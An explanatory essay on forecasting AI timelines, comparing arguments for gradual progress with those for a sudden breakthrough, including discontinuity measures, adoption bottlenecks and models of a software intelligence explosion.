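# Wide distributions over AI timelines: weighing a small chance of a sudden breakthrough against gradual progress

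## What a timeline distribution is and what counts as a sudden breakthrough

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. The dates people give run from next year to the next century. Many forecasters allow for both steady improvement and a discovery that speeds everything up. For example, a planner at a foundation might think steady progress will transform the world around 2040, but also allow a 3% chance each year of a discovery that changes everything. Over a decade, that small annual chance adds up to about 26%, not counting the chance that steady progress transforms the world sooner than expected.

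Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds a view much like the planner's. His median date for full automation is 2040, but in a debate published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave a 10–20% chance to a "software-only singularity" within three years. He meant a feedback loop in which AI systems get better at AI research on a fixed stock of computing power, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Spread evenly, his estimate is between 3.5% and 7% a year. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of the same possibility above 50%.

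Nobody can weigh numbers like these without knowing what event they refer to, and forecasters often mean different events.

### Which event the date refers to

The broadest of the common terms is transformative AI. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. AI qualifies if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a change, or if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment or wages in 2016. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also qualify if they became the main driver of a change that large. A system that only sped up science could qualify,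 so the term is looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

The comparison with the industrial revolution is meant literally, though readers tend to miss this. Muehlhauser (2019) complained in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that it reminded most people of the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. A footnote adds that by 1810 the industrial revolution may already have been bound to transform the world, although most of its effects came later. Two people who expect the same events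 can therefore give different years if one is dating the technology and the other is dating its consequences.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the same term for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold for planning because most plans need to produce results before that point. One reader objected that people could argue for years over whether AI had crossed it. Ord granted that the threshold is vague but saw no better option. With a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, forecasters end up worrying about the last 1% of those jobs, and someone still has to work out how the milestone relates to the deadline that matters.

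*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the fall of 2023, and its results show how much the threshold can move the date. Some were asked when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Others were asked the same about every *occupation*, and their answer was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the 50% dates are some 70 years apart, but framing may be the cause. The occupation group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption.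 AI has advanced a lot since 2023 and the dates themselves are outdated, but the gap is a good reason to check exactly what a survey asked before interpreting its forecasts.

Forecasts from November 2026 depend on a finer distinction, between AI that can replace human AI researchers and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the first, a "superhuman AI researcher", in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give the second only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In their model, the first milestone leads to the second because automated researchers would soon build the better system. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes this link, arguing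 that people with long timelines typically expect progress outside AI research to be limited by things such as data from other fields, and that evidence of AI speeding up AI research doesn't address those limits. Someone could expect the automated researcher in 2027 and still not expect transformative AI until well into the 2030s.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that a "timeline" may be counting down to, including a system with particular abilities, an impact on the physical world, and a point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

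### How to read a spread of dates

A timeline distribution spreads 100% of a forecaster's probability over the dates when a specified event might happen. The height of its density curve shows how likely each year is compared with the others. Its cumulative curve shows the chance that the event has happened by each date, so it never falls. The mode is the most likely year, where the density peaks. The median is the date when the cumulative curve crosses 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date when that curve crosses 10% to the date when it crosses 90%, leaving a 20% chance that the event falls outside the interval.

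In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo forecast when AI would become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that the forecast's mode was 2028, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Although 2028 was the most likely year, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then. He has since moved his forecast to earlier dates.

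The median falls later than the peak because the distribution is right-skewed. The event cannot happen in the past, but there is no limit to how late it can come, so the probability before the peak has to fit into a couple of years while the rest stretches over decades. Only 27% of the probability has accumulated by the peak, and the median comes after another 23 points. The AI Futures Project gives a further reason for the long right side. Computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly further into the future, so the same amount of uncertainty about how much progress is still needed covers more calendar years.

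Comparing a mode with a median can mislead readers. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and in early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date for AGI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, The Washington Post compared the group's old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. His median had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but part of the shift that readers saw came from comparing two different statistics.

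A single year leaves out much of a forecast, even when readers know which statistic it is. Ord divided Kokotajlo's curve by US presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who heard "2030" and prepared only for the next term would be covering about a third of the probability. Ord's own curve for transformative AI is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, from the research group AI Impacts, recommends always giving at least two points on the distribution, such as the 20% and 80% dates.

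These curves look more precise than they are. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to three points from each respondent, then averaged the curves. Half the respondents named the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about all tasks, the median was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who named probabilities. Since the wording of a question can double the median estimate, a difference of two or three years between forecasters' medians doesn't mean much.

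### Jumps, speed and dates

Whether AI progress will jump above its past trend, how fast it will go, and when it will reach the threshold are separate questions, and answering one does little to answer the others. People often confuse them by saying that AI will arrive "suddenly" when they mean soon. A jump removes the warning that a visible trend would have given a planner, speed determines how much time there is between the warning and the event, and the date determines whether a ten-year project will be finished by then.

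The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is an example of gradual progress that produces a superhuman AI researcher soon. One of their methods assumes AI will keep improving at its recent rate in "research taste" (roughly, skill at choosing which experiments are worth running). This gives a date of July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of how much AI boosts their work gives mid-2028. None of these methods requires a discovery; the dates are early because the trend is steep and the threshold is close.

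Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argued for years that AI would advance continuously, with powerful systems coming before overwhelming ones. But he also thinks superintelligence could come soon. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

A breakthrough can be sudden even if its median date is late. Suppose general intelligence depends on one simple algorithm that nobody has found, so that discovering it might bring a great leap. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes this argument but finds it weak. If the chance of discovery is 2% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 34 years. That puts the median around 2060, though the change would still be abrupt. There is also an 18%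 chance of discovery within the first ten years. The most likely single year is the next one, because the discovery can happen in a later year only if it hasn't happened before then.

### Measuring suddenness

One way to define a sudden breakthrough is as what AI Impacts calls a discontinuity, an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years the old trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Computer chess ratings, for example, show a discontinuity in 2007 equal to a little over five years of earlier progress.

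AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* uses the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, which puts the trend at 610 today. If a new machine scores 650, it is 40 units above the trend, so the jump is worth 20 years of progress at the earlier rate. But if the measure had been rising by ten units a year, the trend would have reached 650 anyway and there would be no discontinuity. When the trend is steep, even a very large advance may not count as a discontinuity, which is one reason why the absence of jumps is not very reassuring.

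The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past progress. According to AI Impacts (2015), the steamship *Great Eastern* was a jump of around 400 years in ship size if one expects exponential growth, but only 11 or 13 years on a hyperbolic curve, where growth itself keeps speeding up. AI Impacts acknowledges that it relies on judgment to choose the curve. It also excludes measures that start from zero, such as the number of scooters of a particular brand, because the first scooter would count as infinitely many years of progress despite being irrelevant to planning.

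A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. As Lifland and colleagues report, METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the faster pace lasts, it is a trend break. A trend break is easy to underrate compared with a jump because its effect builds over time. After a five-year jump, progress continues at the old rate and stays five years ahead of the old trend. After the rate doubles, progress is only one year ahead at the end of the first year, but it catches up with the jump after five years and then keeps pulling ahead.

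Erdil's software-only singularity belongs with the trend breaks, even though most people would call it sudden. AI Impacts notes that each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the one before, so there is strictly no discontinuity, but if the growth rate climbs quickly enough, the result looks much like one from outside. Whether this distinction matters to the planner depends on how quickly she can act. If her projects take five years, a loop that runs its course in six months is effectively a jump for her. A government that tracks the pace of research inside AI companies could still use those months to respond.

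A breakthrough, in the sense of a single discovery or method that makes many capabilities possible at once, may or may not cause a discontinuity. AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the 2012 program behind the rise of modern computer vision, did not reduce the share of images labeled incorrectly by more than ten years' worth of progress at once. So the planner's 3% could refer to the chance of an important discovery or to the chance that a discovery brings transformative AI at once, which must be smaller.

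The phrase "fat tail" is also used in two ways. A tail is fat when its probability falls more slowly than an exponential curve, so that extreme values stay credible. Eli Lifland applied the phrase to dates in 2022, when he wrote that his median was about 2050 "with a fat right tail", as the AI Futures Project records. He meant that AGI might take far longer than that. Other people apply it to the sizes of advances, meaning that one step could equal decades of ordinary progress, which makes an early surprise more likely.

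## The case for expecting gradual progress

People who expect gradual progress think that a single step equal to decades of progress is very unlikely, at least at the point where it would matter. AI Impacts and Paul Christiano published versions of this case within a day of each other in February 2018. AI Impacts argued from the history of technology, and Christiano argued from what happens when many people compete to improve something. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has since added an argument about how slowly organizations change. Someone can accept all of these arguments and still expect transformative AI soon.

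### Large jumps are rare

AI Impacts argues that someone who knew only that AI was a technology should expect few large jumps, because few technologies have had them on measures that people care about. When the group published its argument, it had confirmed about five jumps worth more than ten years of progress. Expecting AI to be different therefore requires a reason, and AI Impacts found none of the reasons it had collected convincing. It still calls the question open. Katja Grace, who started the collection, knew that many people who had thought about the subject saw a substantial chance of a "local takeoff", a sudden leap in the abilities of one group's AI. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, concluded that she was "probably missing things".

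Grace explained in an interview with Filan, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, that even if a technology has a fair chance of jumping at some point in its history, the chance that it jumps at one particular level of progress is much lower. For example, if AI had a 25% chance of one large jump, and the jump were equally likely to come at any of ten stages, the chance that it would come at the stage just before transformative AI would be only 2.5%.

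Human evolution is the best-known reason for treating AI as an exception to gradual progress. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, but only humans build nuclear reactors. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander calculates that if animal evolution began about 500 million years ago and AI research in 1955, the seven million years separating chimps from humans correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimp-level AI would probably do little for the economy, so on this analogy AI would go from being of little use to matching humans in about a year.

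Christiano and AI Impacts both reply that evolution was not selecting for science or technology. Small changes might have made chimps much better at both, but selection did not favor them. Alexander compares this to a company that designs excellent products for years without a sales department, then creates one and goes from almost no sales to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople at the start. AI developers care whether their systems are useful, so they should make the easy improvements early. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which lets groups build on what others have learned.

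This reply makes evolution a weaker guide to AI, but it doesn't show that AI will develop smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects a sudden transition, made this objection in a published conversation (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes made a huge range of abilities possible at once. If a small change to a brain can do that, AI researchers might come across a similar one.

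Even if intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, as some people who expect a jump believe, progress could still be gradual. Such an algorithm is plausible because evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, which suggests there may not be much to find, and because the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that a lot of intellectual work requires. But if deep learning, the method behind today's AI, already is that algorithm, most of the remaining work is to add computing power and make adjustments, which would usually bring steady progress. A jump is more likely if nobody has found the algorithm yet, but AI Impacts points out that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare.

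The ease of copying AI gives little reason to expect a sudden jump. Training an advanced system takes enormous effort, but its developer can then run huge numbers of copies. The same is true of all software, which rarely causes jumps because each new program replaces one that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts uses the example of an audio player, which can spread to millions of computers without changing much because those computers already have one. If human-level AI appeared tomorrow in a world with nothing close to it, copying would make the effects much larger, but the jump would already have happened when somebody built the first system.

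AI Impacts also considers whether AGI could "start high", scoring well on some important measure the first time it worked. The first airplane flew neither far nor fast, but it was already 40 feet wide. AGI might likewise begin with an ability that nobody had measured before, at a level that transforms the economy. AI Impacts replies that an ability this important would also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. The airplane's width could start high because width did not matter much. The group concedes that it may have failed to check very broad measures after unusual inventions.

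The replies about the simple algorithm and about starting high both depend on jumps having been rare in the past, so both would be weaker if jumps were more common than AI Impacts thought. The reply about copying would be less affected because it also explains why copying alone doesn't cause a jump.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that jumps should be rare because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the impressive version, so someone will probably build the worse one first. An AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with nearly as much economic growth and military power. Weaker systems should therefore have changed a great deal by the time the most powerful ones arrive.

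Competition supports gradual progress because it stops people from leaving large gains unclaimed. AI Impacts imagines guns that become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at 500 meters per second. If current guns reach only 100, manufacturers will pay almost a hundred times as much to reach 500. When one succeeds, bullet speed may jump, but the new gun costs so much more that value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they were a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

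AI Impacts doesn't know how well the evidence supports this theory. The gun makers in the example also know that 500 is the number to aim for, and AI researchers may not know their equivalent. People can't bid up the price of a discovery if they don't know it's possible.

Yudkowsky mostly disputes the second half of Christiano's argument. He accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that they have nearly as much effect. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their famous airplane, but not ones that flew 80% slower, and that no one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples show that a technology can be 95% finished and have almost no impact. It is harder to tell how often this happens, since both men were choosing examples that suited them. According to Astral Codex Ten,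 Christiano himself gave about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden transition to extremely powerful AI. The two later turned part of their disagreement into a bet.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. Before any system is great at AI research, some system will be mediocre at it and will speed up the work a little. Grace told Filan something similar. For an intelligence explosion to start without warning, AI's contribution to AI research would have to go suddenly from poor to very good, which would itself be a jump. The recent speed-up at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI, looks a lot like the mediocre stage that Christiano predicted, but it isn't evidence of how long that stage will last.

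### The doubling test

Christiano expressed his view as a prediction about the world economy. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also expects it to double in eight years before it doubles in two.

World output now grows about 2.8% a year, so it doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. If growth rose to 10%, then 15%, 25% and 30%, output would double over those four years, and Christiano's prediction would come true even if output doubled again in the fifth. If growth stayed near 3% and then jumped to 100%, he would be wrong. His prediction is compatible with changes far faster than any in economic history, as long as a less extreme period comes first.

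This is why Christiano thinks gradual progress can mean larger effects sooner. If superintelligence arrives suddenly in 2035, the world of 2033 may look fairly ordinary, whereas if it arrives gradually by the same date, AI is already driving extraordinary growth in 2033. Gradual progress would also give governments time to react and let researchers test weaker systems before anyone built the most dangerous ones.

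Yudkowsky called it disingenuous to present the gradual view as the one that predicts earlier effects. He argued that the arrival date of superintelligence isn't fixed, and that it would probably come later in a gradual world than in a sudden one. He has a point, because the gradual world is sure to see earlier effects only if both worlds reach superintelligence in the same year. But a gradual world would still change more *before* superintelligence arrived, and that is more useful to know for most plans.

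### Why Adam Gleave expected no jump in 2019

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019) reports that Gleave, then a PhD student working on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, thought discontinuous progress extremely unlikely. He believed AI had advanced through many accumulated tricks and a lot of computing power, so he didn't expect one sudden insight to complete it.

He didn't expect a sudden jump in computing power either, because well-funded organizations were already spending billions of dollars on it and designing special chips for AI. He could imagine an exception if funding collapsed and later returned, since researchers would then gain years of hardware improvements at once.

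Gleave did see ways a jump could happen. A system can improve suddenly during training, though he expected that someone would already have trained one nearly as good. Developers might also combine many narrow systems into a whole that was far better than a combination of only half of them. He doubted this too, because people could usually do the work of any missing systems.

He also believed deep learning was slowing down. It was producing fewer big achievements than in 2012 and 2013, and he thought methods that needed huge amounts of computing power would probably reach their limits without new ideas. He gave a 10–20% chance that small variations on 2019 techniques would lead to AGI.

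The belief in a slowdown turned out to be wrong. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 the next year, and progress since then has been fast enough that, as Narayanan reports, AI now writes close to 100% of the code at many companies and teams. But Gleave's reasons for doubting a jump didn't depend on a slowdown, since tricks and computing power can add up quickly. He said very fast exponential growth wouldn't surprise him much.

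### Slow adoption and learning on the job

Newer arguments for gradual change focus on what happens after a lab builds something. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one such argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They divide technological change into invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, illustrates the stages with a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation) and law firms adopting the tool in large numbers (diffusion). A breakthrough can speed up invention without speeding up diffusion much.

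Narayanan also thinks the outside world limits how fast AI itself can develop. He debated this with Ajeya Cotra in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* in April 2025. Cotra was then an adviser at the foundation Open Philanthropy and has since joined METR. Narayanan argued that an AI agent has to learn how to handle unusual cases, often by doing real tasks inside real organizations. That takes time, and people don't like being test subjects for a system that makes expensive mistakes. He thought this explained why AI research tools were already more useful than shopping agents, since a bad paragraph in a report does little harm but a bad purchase loses money.

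Cotra mainly doubted that AI would need all that experience. Companies might train it on games, code and simulations until it could learn a new job from very little data. She suggested that 10 million attempts at video games might reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She also worried that companies would use AI mostly to speed up their own research and put off building good products. Progress could then be continuous inside the companies but still shock everyone else.

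They also had different events in mind. Narayanan was thinking about how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, including cautious fields such as medicine and law. Cotra wanted to know where the first explosive consequences might appear. These could come from a harmful use that no regulator had approved, which slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference that AI capabilities in software engineering and AI research were advancing very rapidly. He still held that his framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) broke the pattern. His main evidence was that software output had not exploded, as many people a year earlier had expected it to once AI could write nearly all the code. Narayanan writes that many teams have now reached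 that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and the benefits to users remain unclear. People still do the work between the tasks, which is hard to specify and therefore hard to hand over to AI.

That is good evidence against the idea that automating a task immediately transforms an industry. It is weaker evidence about what happens if AI also takes over the work between the tasks. Narayanan accepts this, and says the human bottleneck could disappear if AI achieves fully autonomous self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization that will study both the bottlenecks and the prospects of self-improvement. They still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI capabilities do.

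Slow adoption also causes a problem for Christiano's test. He expects weaker AI to transform the economy before the most powerful AI arrives, but that can't happen if businesses and regulators take decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky gives the example of vaccines, where designing one in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval and production take up most of it. If capabilities improve quickly and adoption stays slow, economic growth could look ordinary until AI is powerful enough to get around these obstacles. People would then get very little warning from the economy, even if every step inside the labs was gradual.

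### What would count against the gradual view

The doubling test would settle the argument too late to be useful. If world output doubled in one year without first doubling over a four-year period, Christiano's prediction would be wrong, but the transformation would already be under way.

AI Impacts named evidence that could arrive sooner and would weaken its case for gradual progress. It would expect more jumps around AGI if recent AI progress included even one substantial jump on a measure that people were already trying to improve. One candidate was AlphaZero, a program that learned several board games, but AI Impacts had not investigated it. The group would also take the simple-algorithm argument seriously if simple inventions tended to cause jumps and there were strong reasons to think intelligence was unusually simple. Good quantitative models showing that AI's feedback loop leads to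 very fast growth would strengthen the case for an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan offered tests of his view that people can run on actual products. In the debate with Cotra, he said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He didn't expect high costs to last. A real-world skill that AI had learned almost entirely in a lab would also count against his view, as would a general assistant, available by 2026, that could handle email and book flights well enough for people to want to use it. Rapid progress in coding is weaker evidence, because code is easy to collect and most mistakes are easy to fix. But Narayanan's speed limit is also weakest in coding, and because coding feeds directly into AI research, faster progress there could do the most to speed up everything else.

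Gradual progress could still produce transformative AI soon, possibly before any sudden discovery. If the planner accepted this whole case, she would have reason to lower her 3% annual chance of a sudden discovery, but not to move her main date later than 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Alexander compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. If AI reached Davidson's 20% mark in 2028, gradual progress would produce superhuman systems by about 2032.

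## The case for taking a sudden breakthrough seriously

Most people who take a sudden breakthrough seriously accept that large jumps are rare but think AI could be an exception. Their arguments cover three ways a jump could happen. Researchers could find an important idea that today's systems lack. A steadily improving quantity could cross a threshold beyond which its effects are much larger. Or AI could speed up AI research enough to start a feedback loop. These routes would give different amounts of warning, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

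### A missing idea

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, makes the most detailed recent argument that superintelligence depends on an idea nobody has found yet. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, whatever developers add to them. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap to superintelligence.) He expects someone to find a different kind of learning algorithm. He thinks superintelligence will follow within two years of that algorithm first doing anything impressive, and possibly within the same week.

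Byrnes points to the human brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning procedure. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to add anything complicated after humans split from chimps. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers of the cortex do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a cortex does.

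If someone found the algorithm, AI would gain many abilities at around the same time. A person who has never piloted a remote-controlled robot can get much better at it within a few hours, using the brain she already has. Byrnes expects the new AI to learn in the same way, so one system could learn robotics, industrial design or how to run a company without a separate research project for each. Narayanan's argument that AI must learn on the job would still apply, but the learning might take days instead of years.

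Byrnes expects little warning because the new algorithm would learn differently from language models. Language models learn mostly by imitating human writing, so they pick up a lot of human knowledge early and become useful long before they are brilliant. The new algorithm would start from nothing, as AlphaZero did with board games. While it was weak, language models would do everything better, so it would attract few users and little money. Byrnes also thinks anything stopping it from becoming superintelligent would stop it from doing useful intellectual work at all. By the time it was useful, its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. He guesses they would need only 0–30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*.

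A forecaster who tracks language models would therefore be watching the wrong systems. Data on computing power might not help either, since Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. He expects the developers to improve the system rather than sell it, so the economy would look fairly ordinary until superintelligence arrived, and Christiano's four-year doubling of world output would never happen.

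These arguments don't imply that a breakthrough will come early. In 2025, Byrnes guessed "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. Given where the research stood, he doubted that anyone would succeed in under five years, but he didn't rule it out. A planner who adopted his view would put less than 3% on each of the next few years and more on the 2030s.

One objection is that someone would already have found the algorithm, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that valuable discoveries rarely go unnoticed for long, but he gives exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that was still unproved in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026, but it had been open since 1859, so it remains a good example of how long a discovery can take. However, the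 proof casts some doubt on his belief that language models will stay ordinary research tools, like Google. AI that helps settle famous problems in mathematics might also help find a missing idea in AI. That makes the discovery more likely, but it also makes it more likely that existing methods will transform the world first.

One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* argues in a reply that even a completely new algorithm would arrive more gradually. The reader expects somebody to build a worse version first and combine it with language models. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card, someone would use a far larger cluster to train a system that automated big parts of AI research. The reader adds that today's language models took years to get working, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core, and that Go programs took many years to pass through the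 range of human ability.

Byrnes had partly anticipated this. He argued that if progress stays gradual after the algorithm starts to work, something must be holding it back, and he couldn't see what would. The reader suggests that early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a brain, and that closing the gap would take a while. This seems more likely than Byrnes's estimate of 0–30 person-years, which rests mainly on his intuition that intelligence has a simple core. But one or two years of warning wouldn't help a planner much if they need five to prepare.

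Another reader asked why someone who had given up on language models would expect a replacement within a decade, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's method. One answer was that experiments have become cheap. A training run that used roughly as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025, and might cost $30,000 by 2030. But the person who gave this answer thought such reasons alone could justify at most a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Spread evenly, that is just under 3% a year, so the planner's figure is about as high as this argument can support.

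### A threshold

A sudden change can happen without a new idea. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If *k* is 0.99, 1,000 splits cause 990 in the next generation, then about 980, and the reaction eventually dies out. If *k* is 1.01, they cause 1,010, then about 1,020, and after 1,000 generations the reaction is about 21,000 times its original size. A 2% increase in *k* can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that can drive a reactor or a bomb.

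The reaction does give some warning. Below the threshold, a single split leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) splits, including the first, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built the first reactor at the University of Chicago by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted roughly which layer would make the reaction sustain itself. The amount of useful power the pile produced would have given no warning.

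An AI might suddenly go from useless to dependable in its users' eyes even if its error rate had fallen steadily for years. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish only 0.6% of such projects. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. Real systems can detect and fix some of their mistakes, which makes the change less abrupt.

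Removing the last human from a process could have a similar effect. If AI does 90% of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does 99%, the limit is 100 times, and if it does all of the work, human speed no longer limits the project. The human bottleneck that Narayanan describes could therefore disappear quite suddenly.

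The closest parallel to uranium is an AI that improves itself. Suppose each improvement lets the AI make another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.5, the total gain levels off at twice the first improvement. If *k* is 0.9, it levels off at ten times the first. If *k* is above 1, the gains keep growing until something else runs out, such as chips or ideas. Physicists knew from theory why the threshold was 1 and how to measure their distance from it. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI in general, so most talk of thresholds remains an analogy. For AI research, though, economists can at least write down the condition for crossing the threshold.

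### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already making some AI research faster. But progress will keep accelerating only if each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and that requirement grows because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Suppose AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the research done each month doubles. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research effort to date doubles. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one, but with twice as many researchers, it takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long. Progress accelerates only if that ratio is below 1, which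 requires *r* to be greater than 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research nonprofit, gave *r* a central estimate of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table applies the formula to these values, assuming that the first doubling takes six months and that *r* stays constant.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
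|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17 months | 4 years | 11 years | thousands of years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | about 3 years |
| 3.6 | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months | 15 months |

At the low end of the range, the feedback fades almost immediately, and people would have to rely on more chips or their own ideas. At the central value, progress accelerates, but not by much at first. A thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about three years instead of five. Only the upper part of the range produces what most people would call an explosion.

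An explosion could also be fast from the beginning, even with *r* only a little above 1. In an earlier worked example, Davidson supposed that the next doubling of software efficiency would need four million researcher-years. A company with enough computing power to train an AI that could do this work might be able to run 100 million copies of it, which would finish within a month if they could work perfectly in parallel.

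AI researchers probably can't work perfectly in parallel, because they need chips to test their ideas and many of them might have to wait for the same training run. If doubling their number raised research output by only 50%, *r* would have to exceed 1.7 for progress to keep accelerating. Software must also have some limit, and *r* will probably fall as researchers approach it.

Davidson and Houlden's overall guess was that, once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60% chance that the feedback would squeeze more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would squeeze in more than ten. If the planner gave full automation a 50% chance of happening by 2030, she would put the chance of full automation by then, followed by the larger speed-up, at about 10%. Her 3% a year would add up to about the same over three and a half years.

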